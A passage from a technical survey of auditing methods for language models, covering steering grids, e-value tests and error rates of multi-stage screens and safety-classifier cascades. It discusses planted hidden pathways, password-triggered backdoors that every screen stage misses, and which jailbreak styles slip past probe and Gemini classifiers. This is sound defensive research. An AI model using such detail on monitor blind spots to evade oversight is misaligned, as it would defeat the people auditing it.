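If a neuron's value is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, setting it to zero is a dose of −2, well past the −1 of a full swap. For another neuron with values of 3 and −1, setting it to zero is a dose of only −0.5. An auditor who ablates both neurons is therefore testing them at quite different doses.

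Ahmad and colleagues used this scale to study compensation in four models that judged whether statements were true. They varied the dose on the one or two neurons that contributed most to the verdict and measured the contributions of 81 later parts. Between doses of 1 and −1, 68 of the 81 responded roughly in a straight line:

$$\text{contribution} = \text{baseline} + \gamma\lambda$$

In 52 of the 68, the slope $\gamma$ was negative. Most of these "counterweights" push against the correct verdict even in the unmodified model, and push less as the main neurons weaken. The researchers conclude that a part that seems to compensate for an ablation may only be pushing less against the correct verdict. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at two doses in between, typically to within 9% of a part's range.

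In the names task, seven of the ten testable GPT-2 heads were also counterweights, which fits poorly with the idea of dormant backups. Intermediate doses can help distinguish counterweights from dormant backups. In the toy model, *B* does nothing until *A* falls below 9, whereas a counterweight would respond to the smallest change in *A*. The difference is useful to an auditor because only a counterweight is already active in the intact model.

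### Steering grids

Researchers usually label a feature from the text that activates it most, then check the label by steering that feature at one strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) instead tried many strengths, and compared steering one feature with steering several together or steering in a random direction.

One feature in Qwen3-1.7B had the label "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The researchers asked the model questions such as "Are you sentient?" and collected 96 answers at each strength:

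| Steering strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Answers flagged as broken | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |

Strengthening the feature removed the disclaimers, which should not have happened if the feature simply caused them. At +500, the model often wrote like a contemplative philosopher instead. The label correctly described when the feature was active, but it did not predict the effect of strengthening it.

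The second row of the table is misleading. At +500, the variety of words had fallen to 46% of its normal level and only 12 of the 96 answers were free of recycled phrases, so the change of style was partly a breakdown of the text. The usual detector for broken text missed this because it looks for very short answers and immediate repetition. A feature in Gemma 2 2B gave cleaner evidence. Subtracting it at a strength of 200 reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97% to 61% and raised the share written in a collective "we" voice from 6% to 100%, while the variety of words stayed almost normal. A screen of the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no other coherent change of this kind, so it is unclear how common such features are.

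Another Qwen feature shows why an auditor should measure damage at every strength. Its label concerned metaphysical questions, and it normally promoted philosophical words. At a strength of +1,000, those words almost disappeared, but 89% of the answers were word loops or nonsense. Without a measure of damage, this would have looked like another feature with a second effect.

Steering several features together revealed effects that tests of single features missed. The researchers subtracted three features related to philosophy and the self at a strength of 500 each. In 7 of 72 cases, the model's answer to an ordinary request kept its format but lost its content, such as a soup recipe filled with meaningless codes. Subtracting just one of the three features, at a strength that disturbed the activations by a similar amount, produced such codes in 1 of 90 answers. Steering with 50 random directions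 produced them in 6 of 2,400.

Five other sets of three features produced none in 360 answers, although they often damaged the text in other ways. Steering along the random directions also reduced the variety of words by about a third. So a comparison with only the unsteered model would have overstated how much of the damage was specific to the three features.

### Can discovery scores replace interventions?

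Steering at many strengths takes a lot of computation, which could be avoided if a feature's activity predicted its effect. In an October 2026 study, Guo and colleagues compared how well gradients and probes predict the effects of steering and ablation.

For small steering steps, the gradient predicted the effect almost exactly, while the probe typically overestimated it more than a hundredfold. The researchers had chosen these features for their large probe coefficients, which would exaggerate the gap. But among features they chose with a different discovery method, the gradient's prediction was still typically only 3% to 5% of the probe's.

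For about a third of the features selected in GPT-2 and two Gemma models, the probe missed the effect of ablation, predicting almost none where the gradient predicted one. Nearly all of those features were inactive at the last token, the only position the probe covered.

When the researchers steered at five times a feature's highest observed activation, the true effect usually differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half. But in every model and task, sets of features chosen by gradient had larger ablation effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or probe coefficient.

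*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, May 2026) seems to contradict this. The researchers matched SAE features in Gemma 2 9B to the tags that users give posts on Stack Exchange, such as "baseball". They kept the features that were active on posts with a tag and rarely active on others. They also filtered the features by an "output score", which estimates how well a feature will steer the model. Then they steered with each feature, and a language model graded whether the answers were fluent, followed the instruction and included the topic. Removing the output score filter made little difference, which the researchers call surprising.

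The two results are compatible because Guo and colleagues prove only that activity alone cannot guarantee an effect. Activity can still be a good guide in particular cases, such as topics, since a feature that responds to text about baseball will often promote words about baseball. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the best of 20 strengths separately for each feature and checked only whether the topic appeared, whereas Guo and colleagues asked how far, and in which direction, a specified change would move a specified answer.

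An auditor looking for deception has a harder task, because a feature can represent deception without causing it. Feature activity may be enough to draw up a shortlist, and Jørgensen and Hansen's result supports that use. But they too had to steer with the features to find out whether the selection had worked.

### Evidence that an auditor can check at any time

An auditor who ablates a feature on one prompt after another will want to stop once the answer is clear. Ordinary p-values are unsuitable for this, because checking after every prompt and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 makes a false hit more likely.

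An e-value avoids the problem because the auditor can check it after every prompt. It is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the feature has no effect, so a feature with no effect has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching an e-value of 20. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that the product of e-values from successive rounds is also a valid e-value, and compares this running product to a gambler's wealth. If the feature has no effect, the bets are fair at best, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 times the starting stake is still at most 1 in 20.

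As an example, suppose that on each prompt the auditor ablates the candidate, then ablates a harmless control feature instead, and notes which one reduces the behaviour more. If the candidate is no different from the control, it should win half the time. The e-value after *n* prompts is

$$e_n = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\left[1 + b_t\left(Y_t - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]$$

where $Y_t$ is 1 if the candidate wins and 0 if it loses, and $b_t$ is the size of the bet, which the auditor must fix before seeing the result. With a bet of 1, each win multiplies the e-value by 1.5 and each loss halves it. Nine wins and one loss give 19.2, just short of 20, and another win raises this to 28.8.

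For many features, the e-BH procedure adapts the Benjamini-Hochberg method. It sorts the *K* e-values from largest to smallest and gives the one in position *i* a limit of $K/(qi)$, where *q* is again the target rate. As before, the auditor reports everything down to the last feature that meets its limit. With eight candidates, 14 prompts each and a target of 5%, the result might be:

| Position | Wins out of 14 | e-value | Limit | Reported? |
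|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 14 | 292 | 160 | Yes |
| 2 | 13 | 97 | 80 | Yes |
| 3 | 13 | 97 | 53 | Yes |
| 4 | 12 | 32 | 40 | No |
| 5 | 8 | 0.4 | 32 | No |

The other three candidates score even lower. The auditor can now test the fourth feature on another prompt, and a win would raise its e-value to 49 and put it on the list. According to *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026), e-BH controls the false discovery rate regardless of how the e-values depend on one another. So the overlap between SAE features, which was a problem for the original procedure, is not a problem for e-BH.

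In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera applied e-BH to paired ablations in GPT-2 small. Of 89 candidate features for the names task, six passed at a target false discovery rate of 5%, and five of those had published descriptions that fitted the task. Gaussian knockoffs selected no features from the same data. On an artificial task with known answers, e-BH made no false discoveries in ten runs, and it found features with large effects more often than features with small ones.

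This kind of test can work with few prompts. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) used similar bets to test a set of 13 attention heads in the names task. Copying these heads' activations from an intact prompt into a corrupted one restored about 97% of the model's normal margin. The method needed 102 prompts to establish that the true average was at least 90%, while a simpler method that doesn't account for how little the results vary needed 1,875.

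A large e-value indicates that an effect is consistent, but not that it is large. Ablating *A* in the toy model always lowers the score by 1, so the e-value of *A* would grow with every prompt even though the harmful answer never changed. The e-value of *B* would not grow at all. Asiaee points out that such statistics make the estimate of an effect reliable but don't establish that the experiment measured the right thing.

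### Descriptions in plain English

A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in a few phrases of plain English. One copy of the model writes the description, and a second copy uses it to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The auditors of Claude Opus 4.6 used this method to find activations that seemed to represent an evaluation.

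Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this reward tests whether a description identifies an activation, not whether it explains what the activation does. Similarly, a passport number identifies a person without describing them. For three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals, but this figure does not measure whether any statement in a description is true.

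Their argument is conceptual, but there is also evidence of false descriptions. Munigety, reviewing the original work on the method, notes that the descriptions contain false claims about the input and that the rate of these claims does not fall with training. Broad themes are more reliable than specific details, and a claim that recurs at neighbouring tokens is more reliable than one that appears once.

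An auditor can still use a description as a lead, then test it by intervening on the model. In one of the original experiments, the description of an activation at a line break mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse", rebuilt an activation from each version of the description, and steered the model with the difference between the two activations. About half the time, the next line ended in "mouse".

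That result shows that the activation influences the rhyme. The evidence that a model believes it is being evaluated is weaker. Steering and more realistic prompts changed the descriptions as expected, but Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation representing artificial wording or a familiar test format would respond the same way.

### Activations that the model never produces

All these tests assume the altered model still works in its usual way. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often push activations outside their natural range. Even patching can do this when it replaces only part of an activation. Suppose a model's natural activations all lie within a circle of radius 1, and two prompts produce the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). Replacing the second coordinate of the first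 point with that of the second gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

This may be harmless if the difference doesn't change what the later layers compute. But it could activate a dormant pathway, as in the 2024 patching case, and so produce the expected answer by the wrong mechanism.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect such cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were designed to stay inactive on every test prompt and respond only to unusual internal activity. Liu and Chen then ran 1.4 million interventions and could tell which successful interventions had depended on the pathways by switching the pathways off.

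An obvious check is to measure how far the altered activation lies from natural ones. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures did worse than guessing in every model at identifying successes that used a hidden pathway. The altered activations in those successes were, if anything, closer to natural ones than in the other successes.

Liu and Chen's own check repeats the intervention while holding each later neuron within its range on ordinary prompts with the same answer. If much of the effect disappears, the intervention probably relied on abnormal activity. When a hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, the check ranked a success through the wrong mechanism as more suspect than a genuine one 82% to 100% of the time.

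It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. In the three larger models, the figure fell to between 39% and 70%. A version that also compares combinations of neurons raised the figure to between 73% and 85% in most of those tests. On the "he" or "she" task in Qwen2.5-7B, however, it remained at 48%, no better than guessing.

Interventions optimised for success were especially prone to the problem. When Liu and Chen trained a patching direction for the same task on a model with detectable hidden pathways, 81% to 100% of the direction's successes relied mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, a training penalty for abnormal later activity cut that share from nearly all to under 5%.

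Without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models depended on neurons outside their normal range. But in Qwen2.5-7B, Liu and Chen trained a patching direction for a grammar task while excluding the directions the model normally relies on, and about 30% of that direction's successes depended on out-of-range activity. These are only suspected cases, since nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model.

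## How errors combine across stages

Rankings, counter-screens and interventions all raise false alarms and miss some real mechanisms. The error rates of the whole screen depend on each stage's error rates and on whether the stages tend to fail on the same features.

### The serial rule

In a serial screen, a feature reaches the final report only if every stage flags it. Let stage *i* have sensitivity $s_i$ and false-positive rate $f_i$. The simplest assumption is that the stages err independently given the truth. Dangerous features that pass one stage are then no more and no less likely than other dangerous features to pass the next, and the same goes for harmless ones. For three stages, the rates of the whole screen are

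$$S = s_1 s_2 s_3, \qquad F = f_1 f_2 f_3$$

The assumption applies to dangerous features and harmless features separately. When the two are mixed, the results of two useful tests will be correlated even if the assumption holds, because both tests flag dangerous features more often than harmless ones.

*Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) derives these products for medical tests. It also shows that giving the second test only to people who were positive on the first produces the same combined rates as giving everyone both tests, while using fewer tests.

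Precision also depends on the prevalence, $\pi$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi S}{\pi S + (1-\pi)F}$$

The numerator is the share of all features that are dangerous and reported, and the denominator is the share reported. The same relation is easier to apply stage by stage as odds, meaning the number of dangerous features for each harmless one:

$$\text{odds after stage } i = \text{odds before} \times \frac{s_i}{f_i}$$

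The ratio $s_i/f_i$ is the stage's likelihood ratio. For instance, a stage with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.02 multiplies the odds by 45.

### A million features and three stages

Suppose that a dictionary holds a million features, 20 of them dangerous. An auditor scores every feature with a gradient at a cost of 0.001 units each, ablates those that score highly at 1 unit each, and runs a full set of steering tests on the rest at 50 units each. With made-up but plausible error rates, the screen goes like this:

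| Stage | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Features tested | Dangerous kept | Harmless kept | Precision | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1. Gradient score | 0.90 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 18.0 | 1,000 | 1.8% | 1,000 |
| 2. Ablation | 0.90 | 0.02 | 1,018 | 16.2 | 20 | 45% | 1,018 |
| 3. Steering | 0.95 | 0.05 | 36 | 15.4 | 1 | 94% | 1,810 |

The fractions are averages over many such screens. The odds start at about 1 to 50,000. The three stages multiply them by 900, 45 and 19, which brings them to about 15 to 1.

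The whole screen takes about 3,800 units, whereas steering with all million features would take 50 million. Steering alone would also produce a much worse list, with 19 of the 20 dangerous features and 50,000 harmless ones, because it wrongly flags 5% of harmless features.

The stage that takes the least effort raises precision the most in this example, partly because it keeps so few features. Any stage that keeps 1,000 features out of a million has a false-positive rate of about 0.001, even if it picks them at random. The example also assumes that those 1,000 include 18 of the 20 dangerous features, which is harder to achieve.

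### Later stages cannot recover a miss

The screen loses 4.6 dangerous features: 2.0 at the first stage, 1.8 at the second and 0.8 at the third. Later stages can remove false alarms but cannot recover dangerous features that earlier stages missed. A feature must pass every stage to be reported, so the whole screen cannot be more sensitive than its least sensitive stage. This limit holds whether or not the stages err independently.

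Extra stages reduce sensitivity even when each one is good. Ten independent stages that each catch 95% of dangerous features would together catch only about 60%.

An auditor who checked only the features on the final list could easily miss a poor first stage. If the gradient score's sensitivity were 0.50 instead of 0.90, the screen would report 8.6 dangerous features instead of 15.4. It would still report one harmless feature, so precision would fall only from 94% to 90%.

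*Escalate or Close* (2026) measured the effect of a weak first stage when screening website requests for attacks. The test attacks included a family called traversal that the researchers had left out of the training data. A model called Jev flagged 99% of these attacks when it examined all the traffic. The researchers then formed a cascade by putting a filter that used less compute in front of Jev. The filter forwarded only the 20% of traffic it ranked as most suspicious. The cascade flagged 79% of the traversal attacks when the filter was a small language model, and 19% when it was a simpler filter based on short sequences of text.

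A third filter, a fixed set of rules, did much better on this family, and the cascade flagged 97%. But with the same rules as its first stage, the cascade flagged only 29% of attacks that bypass a login, because the rules scored most of those zero. A first stage can work very well on one kind of target and miss most of another, and an average over both would hide the difference.

*WebOverlay* (2026) looked for overlays on 2,364 web pages and tried using a low-compute detector to choose which pages its main model would check. Any setting that halved the main model's work missed about a third of the real overlays. The paper recommends running the main model on every page when a missed overlay would do damage. An auditor with a million features and a 50-unit steering test cannot run that test on every feature.

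A stage can also lose a feature because the test gave no usable result. *Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin et al., 2026) describes this problem in tools that attack chatbots automatically. When these tools can't score an attempt, they often record it as a failed attack, which makes the chatbot look safer than it is. The same problem can arise in a feature screen when a feature turns the model's text into gibberish at every strength the auditor tries. If this happened with 10% of the dangerous features at the ablation stage, and the auditor counted them as harmless, that stage's sensitivity would fall from 0.90 to 0.81 and the screen would lose another 1.5 dangerous features. Noumi and colleagues put results that nobody could score in a separate category so that they remain visible.

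### When stages share their errors

Independence is a convenient assumption, but the stages of a real audit have a lot in common. In the GPT-4o screen, the same 44 prompts served both to rank the features and to measure the effect of steering. Stages may also share an SAE or a grading model. For two stages, with no assumption about how their errors are related, the joint sensitivity lies between these limits:

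$$\max(0,\ s_1+s_2-1)\ \le\ S\ \le\ \min(s_1,\ s_2)$$

Combined sensitivity reaches its lower limit when the two stages miss different features, because their losses add up. It reaches its upper limit when the less sensitive stage misses everything that the other one misses, so the other stage adds no losses. Böttcher and colleagues use these limits, known as the Boole–Fréchet inequalities, for medical tests whose results depend on each other. With three stages, the lower limit becomes $s_1+s_2+s_3-2$, or zero if that is negative.

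In the example, the screen finds between 15 and 18 of the 20 dangerous features, depending on how much the stages' misses overlap. If the stages miss features independently, the screen finds 15.4 on average, which is close to the worst case. Overlapping misses help a serial screen because the stages lose the same hard-to-detect features instead of each losing different ones.

The same limits allow between zero and 1,000 harmless features to be flagged at all three stages, so precision could be anywhere from 1.5% to 100%. The 94% figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that the stages raise false alarms independently.

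Even a few artefacts shared across stages can sharply reduce precision. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 false alarms from the first stage are artefacts that also pass the other two. The number of harmless features that pass all three stages then rises from one to about 11, and precision drops from 94% to 58%. With 50 such artefacts, precision drops to 23%.

Testing each stage separately would not reveal the problem, because ten features in a million barely change any stage's false-positive rate. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, which concerns tests for an infection in sheep, gives a formula that includes the dependence. For the false alarms of two stages, it amounts to

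$$F = f_1 f_2 + \text{cov}$$

where the last term is the covariance between the two stages' results on harmless candidates. In the example, $f_1 f_2$ is 0.00002, and the ten artefacts add a covariance of about 0.00001. That corresponds to a correlation of only 0.002, yet it raises the number of harmless features that pass the first two stages by half.

Noumi and colleagues work through a hypothetical case with much higher prevalence, in which 5% of attempts to jailbreak a chatbot succeed. A keyword test catches 90% of the successes but also flags 30% of the failures, so only 14% of the flagged attempts are real successes. Adding a second judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 raises this precision to 57% if its errors are independent of the first test's. If the judge repeats the first test's mistakes, precision stays at 14%. These figures are calculated, not measured,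 but they show why Noumi and colleagues recommend a second stage that relies on a different model or a different kind of evidence. Drug laboratories confirm hits with an orthogonal assay for the same reason.

The product rule becomes exact, with no assumption of independence, if the auditor measures each stage on the features that passed the stages before it:

$$S = s_1 \times s_{2\,|\,1} \times s_{3\,|\,1,2}$$

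Here $s_{2\,|\,1}$ is the sensitivity of the second stage among dangerous features that the first stage flagged, and $s_{3\,|\,1,2}$ is the sensitivity of the third among those flagged by both earlier stages. The false-positive rates multiply in the same way. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains why these conditional rates can differ from the unconditional ones. When two tests tend to agree, the second is more sensitive among cases that the first flagged and less sensitive among cases that the first missed.

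With ten artefacts in the example, the second stage would wrongly flag about 3% of the harmless features that reach it, instead of 2%. The third stage would wrongly flag about 37% of those that reach it, instead of 5%, which would be hard to overlook. An auditor could look for such a jump by running all the stages on a model with no dangerous mechanisms, such as a harmless fine-tune, where every feature that passes a stage is a false alarm. This test would reveal only the artefacts that the harmless model shares with the audited one.

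### Reporting anything that any stage flags

An auditor who worries most about misses could report a feature if any stage flags it. The screen then misses a dangerous feature only if every stage misses it. With independent errors, the rates are

$$S_{\text{any}} = 1-(1-s_1)(1-s_2)(1-s_3), \qquad F_{\text{any}} = 1-(1-f_1)(1-f_2)(1-f_3)$$

In the example, the chance that all three stages miss a dangerous feature is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000. But each stage now adds its own false alarms to the list instead of removing the previous stage's.

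Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, compare these two rules for medical tests and also mention a majority rule, which needs more than half of the tests to be positive. Applied to the million features, the three rules give very different reports:

| A feature is reported if | Dangerous reported | Harmless reported | Precision | Cost |
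|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All three stages flag it | 15.4 | 1 | 94% | 3,800 |
| At least two flag it | 19.6 | 1,070 | 1.8% | 2.0 million |
| Any stage flags it | 19.99 | 69,900 | 0.03% | 50 million |

The estimates of testing effort assume that the auditor stops testing a feature as soon as the outcome is certain. The any-stage rule takes a lot of effort because nearly all features are harmless, and the auditor can dismiss a harmless feature only after testing it at all three stages. Under the serial rule, the auditor dismisses most of them after one test that takes little effort.

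Dependence has the opposite effect under the any-stage rule. Fanshawe and colleagues explain that positive correlation between tests lowers the rule's sensitivity when it occurs in diseased patients and reduces false alarms when it occurs in healthy ones. *Evaluation of the comparative accuracy of the complement fixation test, Western blot*, a comparison of blood tests for the horse disease glanders, notes that this correlation reduces the benefit of combining tests under either rule.

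For an AI audit, this means the figure of 19.99 is too high. Suppose that one of the 20 dangerous mechanisms responds only to a password that none of the prompts contain. All three stages will miss it, so the any-stage rule will find at most 19, and the expected number of misses rises from 0.01 to at least 1. More tests on the same prompts would not find it.

Negative dependence between tests can make a serial screen useless. Fanshawe and colleagues give the extreme case of two tests that always disagree about diseased patients. The serial rule, which requires both tests to be positive, then detects none of these patients, while the any-stage rule detects all of them. The two-way steering test has a mild form of this problem, since requiring both effects would have excluded OpenAI's protective features.

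An auditor can also combine the rules by applying the any-stage rule to the tests that need little compute and the serial rule to the later ones. Suppose two gradient-based scores each have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.001, with independent errors. If the first stage sends on every feature that either score flags, it has a sensitivity of 0.99 and a false-positive rate of 0.002. After the same ablation and steering tests, the screen reports 16.9 dangerous features and two harmless ones, using about 6,900 units of compute. That is nearly twice the original compute for 1.5 more dangerous features, which seems worthwhile in a safety audit. If the two scores miss the same features, though, the extra compute finds no more dangerous features.

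### Measured cascades

Researchers have measured cascades in which a probe on a model's activations selects inputs for a language-model classifier that needs more computation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They used training examples written by GPT-4o and tested the probe on six other datasets. Because the probe reuses activations the model has already computed, it needs about a million times less computation than a mid-sized language-model classifier.

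On its own, the probe was a weak detector. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model classifier. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so about 98% of the probe's flags would have been correct. If only one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes, about 4% of its flags would be correct at the same error rates.

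In the cascade, the probe scored every conversation, and the classifier scored only those closest to the median, where the probe was presumably least certain. For those conversations, the team averaged the two scores. The cascade typically performed as well as a classifier alone with a third to a half of the compute. For example, when the classifier was a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama, running it on 40% of the conversations worked as well as running it on all of them.

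The strongest classifier still did as well alone as in any cascade, though it used more compute. A poor second stage could make results worse. Combining the probe with a small Gemma model guided only by a prompt performed much worse than the probe alone. McKenzie and colleagues note that averaging helps only if the errors of the two scores are sufficiently uncorrelated. They also would not recommend routing the middle scores in a deployed system, where the first stage would be used to flag conversations for further processing.

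*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Google DeepMind tested for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and asks a Gemini model about everything in between. Unlike the first stage of a serial screen, this probe can flag a prompt without a further check, so the Gemini model can't correct false alarms above the upper threshold, just as it can't correct misses below the lower one.

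The probe and the classifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had different weaknesses:

| Prompts | Type of error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary coding requests | False alarms | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless questions about security | False alarms | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks | Misses | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | Misses | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns | Misses | 26.3% | 13.5% |
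| Attacks using known jailbreaks | Misses | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | Misses | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The weighted average error was 2.64% for the probe and 2.04% for Flash. It counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so the probe's average can be below 3% even though it misses 42% of one type of attack. The table also does not show how much the two detectors' errors overlap. Both miss 8.6% of short attacks, and these might be the same attacks or entirely different ones.

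The best cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything. The paper says 8% of prompts went to Flash in the main text but about 3% in an appendix, and the cost figure fits the smaller share better. The gain in accuracy is uncertain, much more so than the cost saving, because the error bars are wide and overlap. The team also found the lowest error by trying many thresholds on the test data, which tends to make the result look better than it is.

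Anthropic has tested a purely serial version. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, treated every prompt below the first-stage threshold as harmless and sent the rest to their largest classifier. Since nearly all real traffic is harmless, they calculate the cost per prompt as

$$C = c_1 + p\,c_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of the two stages and *p* is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. The best first stages, one of them a probe, cut the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. At some settings, the two stages together did slightly better than the large classifier alone. The researchers think this happened because the two stages made different errors, so the first stage removed many prompts that the second would have wrongly flagged and few that it would have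 rightly flagged.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from a later Anthropic system, which ran a probe on real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received. The system used about 40 times less computation than running a single large classifier on everything. An earlier design used a small language model instead of a probe as its first stage. Only about 10% of the traffic reached the second stage, but the first stage accounted for 77% of the total computation because it ran on every conversation.

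The same team found evidence that probes complement text classifiers well. On attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with one text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers, and used less compute.

All of these systems screen prompts or conversations rather than mechanisms inside a model, so the rules for combining errors carry over to a screen of features, but the error rates do not. These teams could also measure their misses directly, because they had thousands of prompts they knew were harmful. An auditor screening a million features has no such collection of known dangerous mechanisms.

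## Dividing effort between the stages

An auditor with a fixed budget has to decide how many features each stage passes on and how many prompts to spend on each feature. The aim is to miss as few dangerous features as possible without reporting too many harmless ones. Suppose a dictionary has *D* dangerous features and *H* harmless ones, and the whole screen has sensitivity *S* and false-positive rate *F*. The auditor then wants to

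$$\text{minimise } D(1-S) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i N_i\,n_i\,k_i \le B \quad\text{and}\quad HF \le L$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of features that reach stage *i*, $n_i$ is the number of prompts per feature, and $k_i$ is the effort per prompt. *B* is the budget, and *L* is the number of harmless features the auditor will accept in the final report.

### How loose to make the first threshold

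Later stages cannot recover a mechanism that the first stage misses, so the first threshold should be loose when a miss would do serious harm and there are enough resources to run the next test.

Loosening the threshold to catch more dangerous features quickly increases the number of harmless ones that pass. In the earlier example of a million features, 20 of them dangerous, a threshold that passes 0.1% of harmless features catches 90% of the dangerous ones. We assume here that the scores of both groups follow bell curves with the same spread.

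| Harmless features passed on | Dangerous features missed | Features to confirm | Extra confirmations per dangerous feature gained |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01% | 5.1 | 115 | |
| 0.1% | 2.0 | 1,018 | 290 |
| 1% | 0.4 | 10,020 | 5,700 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 100,020 | 230,000 |

Each row requires about ten times as much confirmation work as the row before, and the gain in dangerous features found is smaller each time. The auditor should stop loosening the screen when the next gain no longer justifies the extra work. That point depends on how much effort a confirming test takes.

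In the GPT-4o screen, Wang and colleagues steered with the top 1,000 features, and the final ten all ranked in the top 600. That is mildly reassuring about the cutoff, but they did not steer with any features below rank 1,000.

If the first stage passes on more harmless features, a later stage has to reject more of them. *Two-stage analyses of sequence variants in association with quantitative traits* (Barrett and Nsengimana, 2011) recommends a first threshold that is not too restrictive and a stringent second one. But a stricter final threshold misses more of the dangerous features unless the auditor also gives the final test more data. The next table shows this trade-off for the three-stage example, treating each stage's errors as random variation between prompts.

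| Design | Dangerous reported | Harmless reported | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original screen | 15.4 | 1 | 3,800 |
| First threshold ten times looser | 16.8 | 10 | 21,900 |
| Looser first threshold, stricter steering threshold | 13.4 | 1 | 21,900 |
| The same, with twice as many steering prompts | 17.3 | 1 | 32,800 |
| Original thresholds, twice as many prompts in the first two stages | 18.9 | 1 | 6,000 |

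The third design takes almost six times as much computation as the original and finds fewer dangerous features. The last design finds the most for the computation it uses, but only because of the assumption that errors are random. If attribution patching underestimates a feature because attention is saturated, or a backup pathway hides the effect of an ablation, testing more prompts of the same kind will miss the feature again. A looser threshold can still catch a feature whose score is always too low, unless the score is close to zero. The auditor therefore needs some idea of why features are being missed before deciding where to use more computation.

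### Two-stage designs in genetics

Geneticists have studied this problem in detail. A genome-wide association study compares people who have a disease (cases) with people who don't (controls) at hundreds of thousands of positions in their DNA, called markers. In the two-stage version, researchers test every marker in some of the people, then test only the promising markers in the rest.

Stanhope and Skol (2012), in *Improved Minimum Cost and Maximum Power Two Stage Genome-Wide Association Study Designs*, look for either the lowest cost for a given power (the geneticists' word for sensitivity) or the highest power for a given cost. They set the first threshold to save money on uninteresting markers and rely on the final test to control false reports. Their cheapest designs generally had more power at the first stage than at the second, but the best share of markers to pass to the second stage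 varied from 8.5% in one setting to 0.7% in another.

They also halved the budget for a design with 78% power and recalculated the design. Power fell to 44% with equal numbers of cases and controls, and to 68% with eight controls per case. The recalculated designs typically passed fewer markers on to the next stage and tested them in a larger share of the people. A loose first threshold is therefore not always right, because when money is short it can be better to test a few candidates well than many poorly.

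The confirmation workload also depends on how many hits are redundant. Neighbouring genetic markers are often inherited together, so one real signal can produce a cluster of hits. *Marker selection for whole-genome association studies with two-stage designs* (Li, 2007) grouped correlated neighbours and sent only the strongest marker in each group to the second stage. This cut the markers from 1,846 to 781, with about the same accuracy in locating the disease gene. An auditor could similarly group SAE features that respond to the same text, although Li warns that if the test of a group's representative fails, information about the whole group is lost.

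Even an experienced laboratory may find it hard to predict how much retesting a screen will need. Across 17 drug screens in *Machine Learning Assisted Hit Prioritization for High Throughput Screening in Drug Discovery*, the share of first-stage hits that proved false ranged from 11% to 91%. At those rates, finding 100 real hits takes about 112 retests in one screen and 1,100 in another.

### Judging finalists on new data or on all the data

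After the second stage, researchers can judge the finalists on the second-stage data alone or pool the data from both stages. Pooling is simplest when both stages measure the same thing, such as the effect of an ablation on 20 prompts and then on 40 more. A gradient score and a steering result measure different things, so researchers could not just average them.

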